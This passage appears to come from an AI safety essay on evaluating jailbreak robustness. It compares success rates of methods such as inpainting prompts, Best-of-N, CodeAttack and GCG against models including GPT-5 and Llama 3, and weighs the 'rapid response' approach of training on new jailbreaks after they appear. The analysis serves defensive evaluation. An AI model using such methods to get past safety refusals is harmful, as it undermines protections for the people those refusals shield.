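The same gap affects tests of commercial models. Lüdke and colleagues tried 100 inpainting prompts per request on an August 2025 version of GPT-5, and at least one succeeded for 53% of requests. Best-of-N reached 13%. The paper doesn't list the generators used in GPT-5's refusal training, so we can't tell whether the 13% reflects general robustness or training on similar scrambled prompts.

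A low success rate against "a range of jailbreaks" doesn't show whether the model had trained on them. Only the laboratory that trained the model can settle this, by disclosing its generators in the system card (the report that accompanies a model's release).

### Whether fast coverage is enough

A developer might reply that generalisation matters less than speed. *Rapid Response* (2024) proposes learning to block new kinds of jailbreak soon after they appear, instead of aiming for complete robustness. If most attackers copy published methods, a developer who quickly trains on each new method could stop most attacks without passing a held-out test.

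The experiments above support part of this argument. CodeAttack stopped working after one round of training, and adding GCG to MixAT's training cut GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 22.5% to 2.5%. Training can also be cheap. *MIXAT* estimates that training the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model without GCG takes about two hours on one data-centre chip and costs about $11. Larger models cost more, and a developer must check for new over-refusals, but a response within days seems realistic.

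Covering a new jailbreak quickly can greatly reduce harm. Suppose people try the jailbreak 500 times a day and it works half the time. A developer who covers it in two days allows 500 harmful answers, while one who takes 30 days allows 7,500. If each answer does limited harm, this may be a good reason to deploy the model. The argument is much weaker when a single answer could cause serious harm, because even fast coverage comes after the first successes.

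Fast coverage also depends on the developer noticing the new method. Published jailbreaks are easy to find, but someone who happens to phrase a harmful request in an unfamiliar way may never report that it worked. It does little about such requests unless training on known methods also helps against unknown ones.

Fast coverage can justify a decision to deploy, but it supports only the claim "we cover known methods within two days", and "robust to rephrasing" needs separate evidence. A developer with a rapid process can collect some of that evidence with little extra work by testing the current model on each new method before training on it. If the success rates of new methods fall over time, compared with their rates on a fixed older model, the earlier training is generalizing to methods it didn't include. If they stay high, the developer is only covering each method after it appears.
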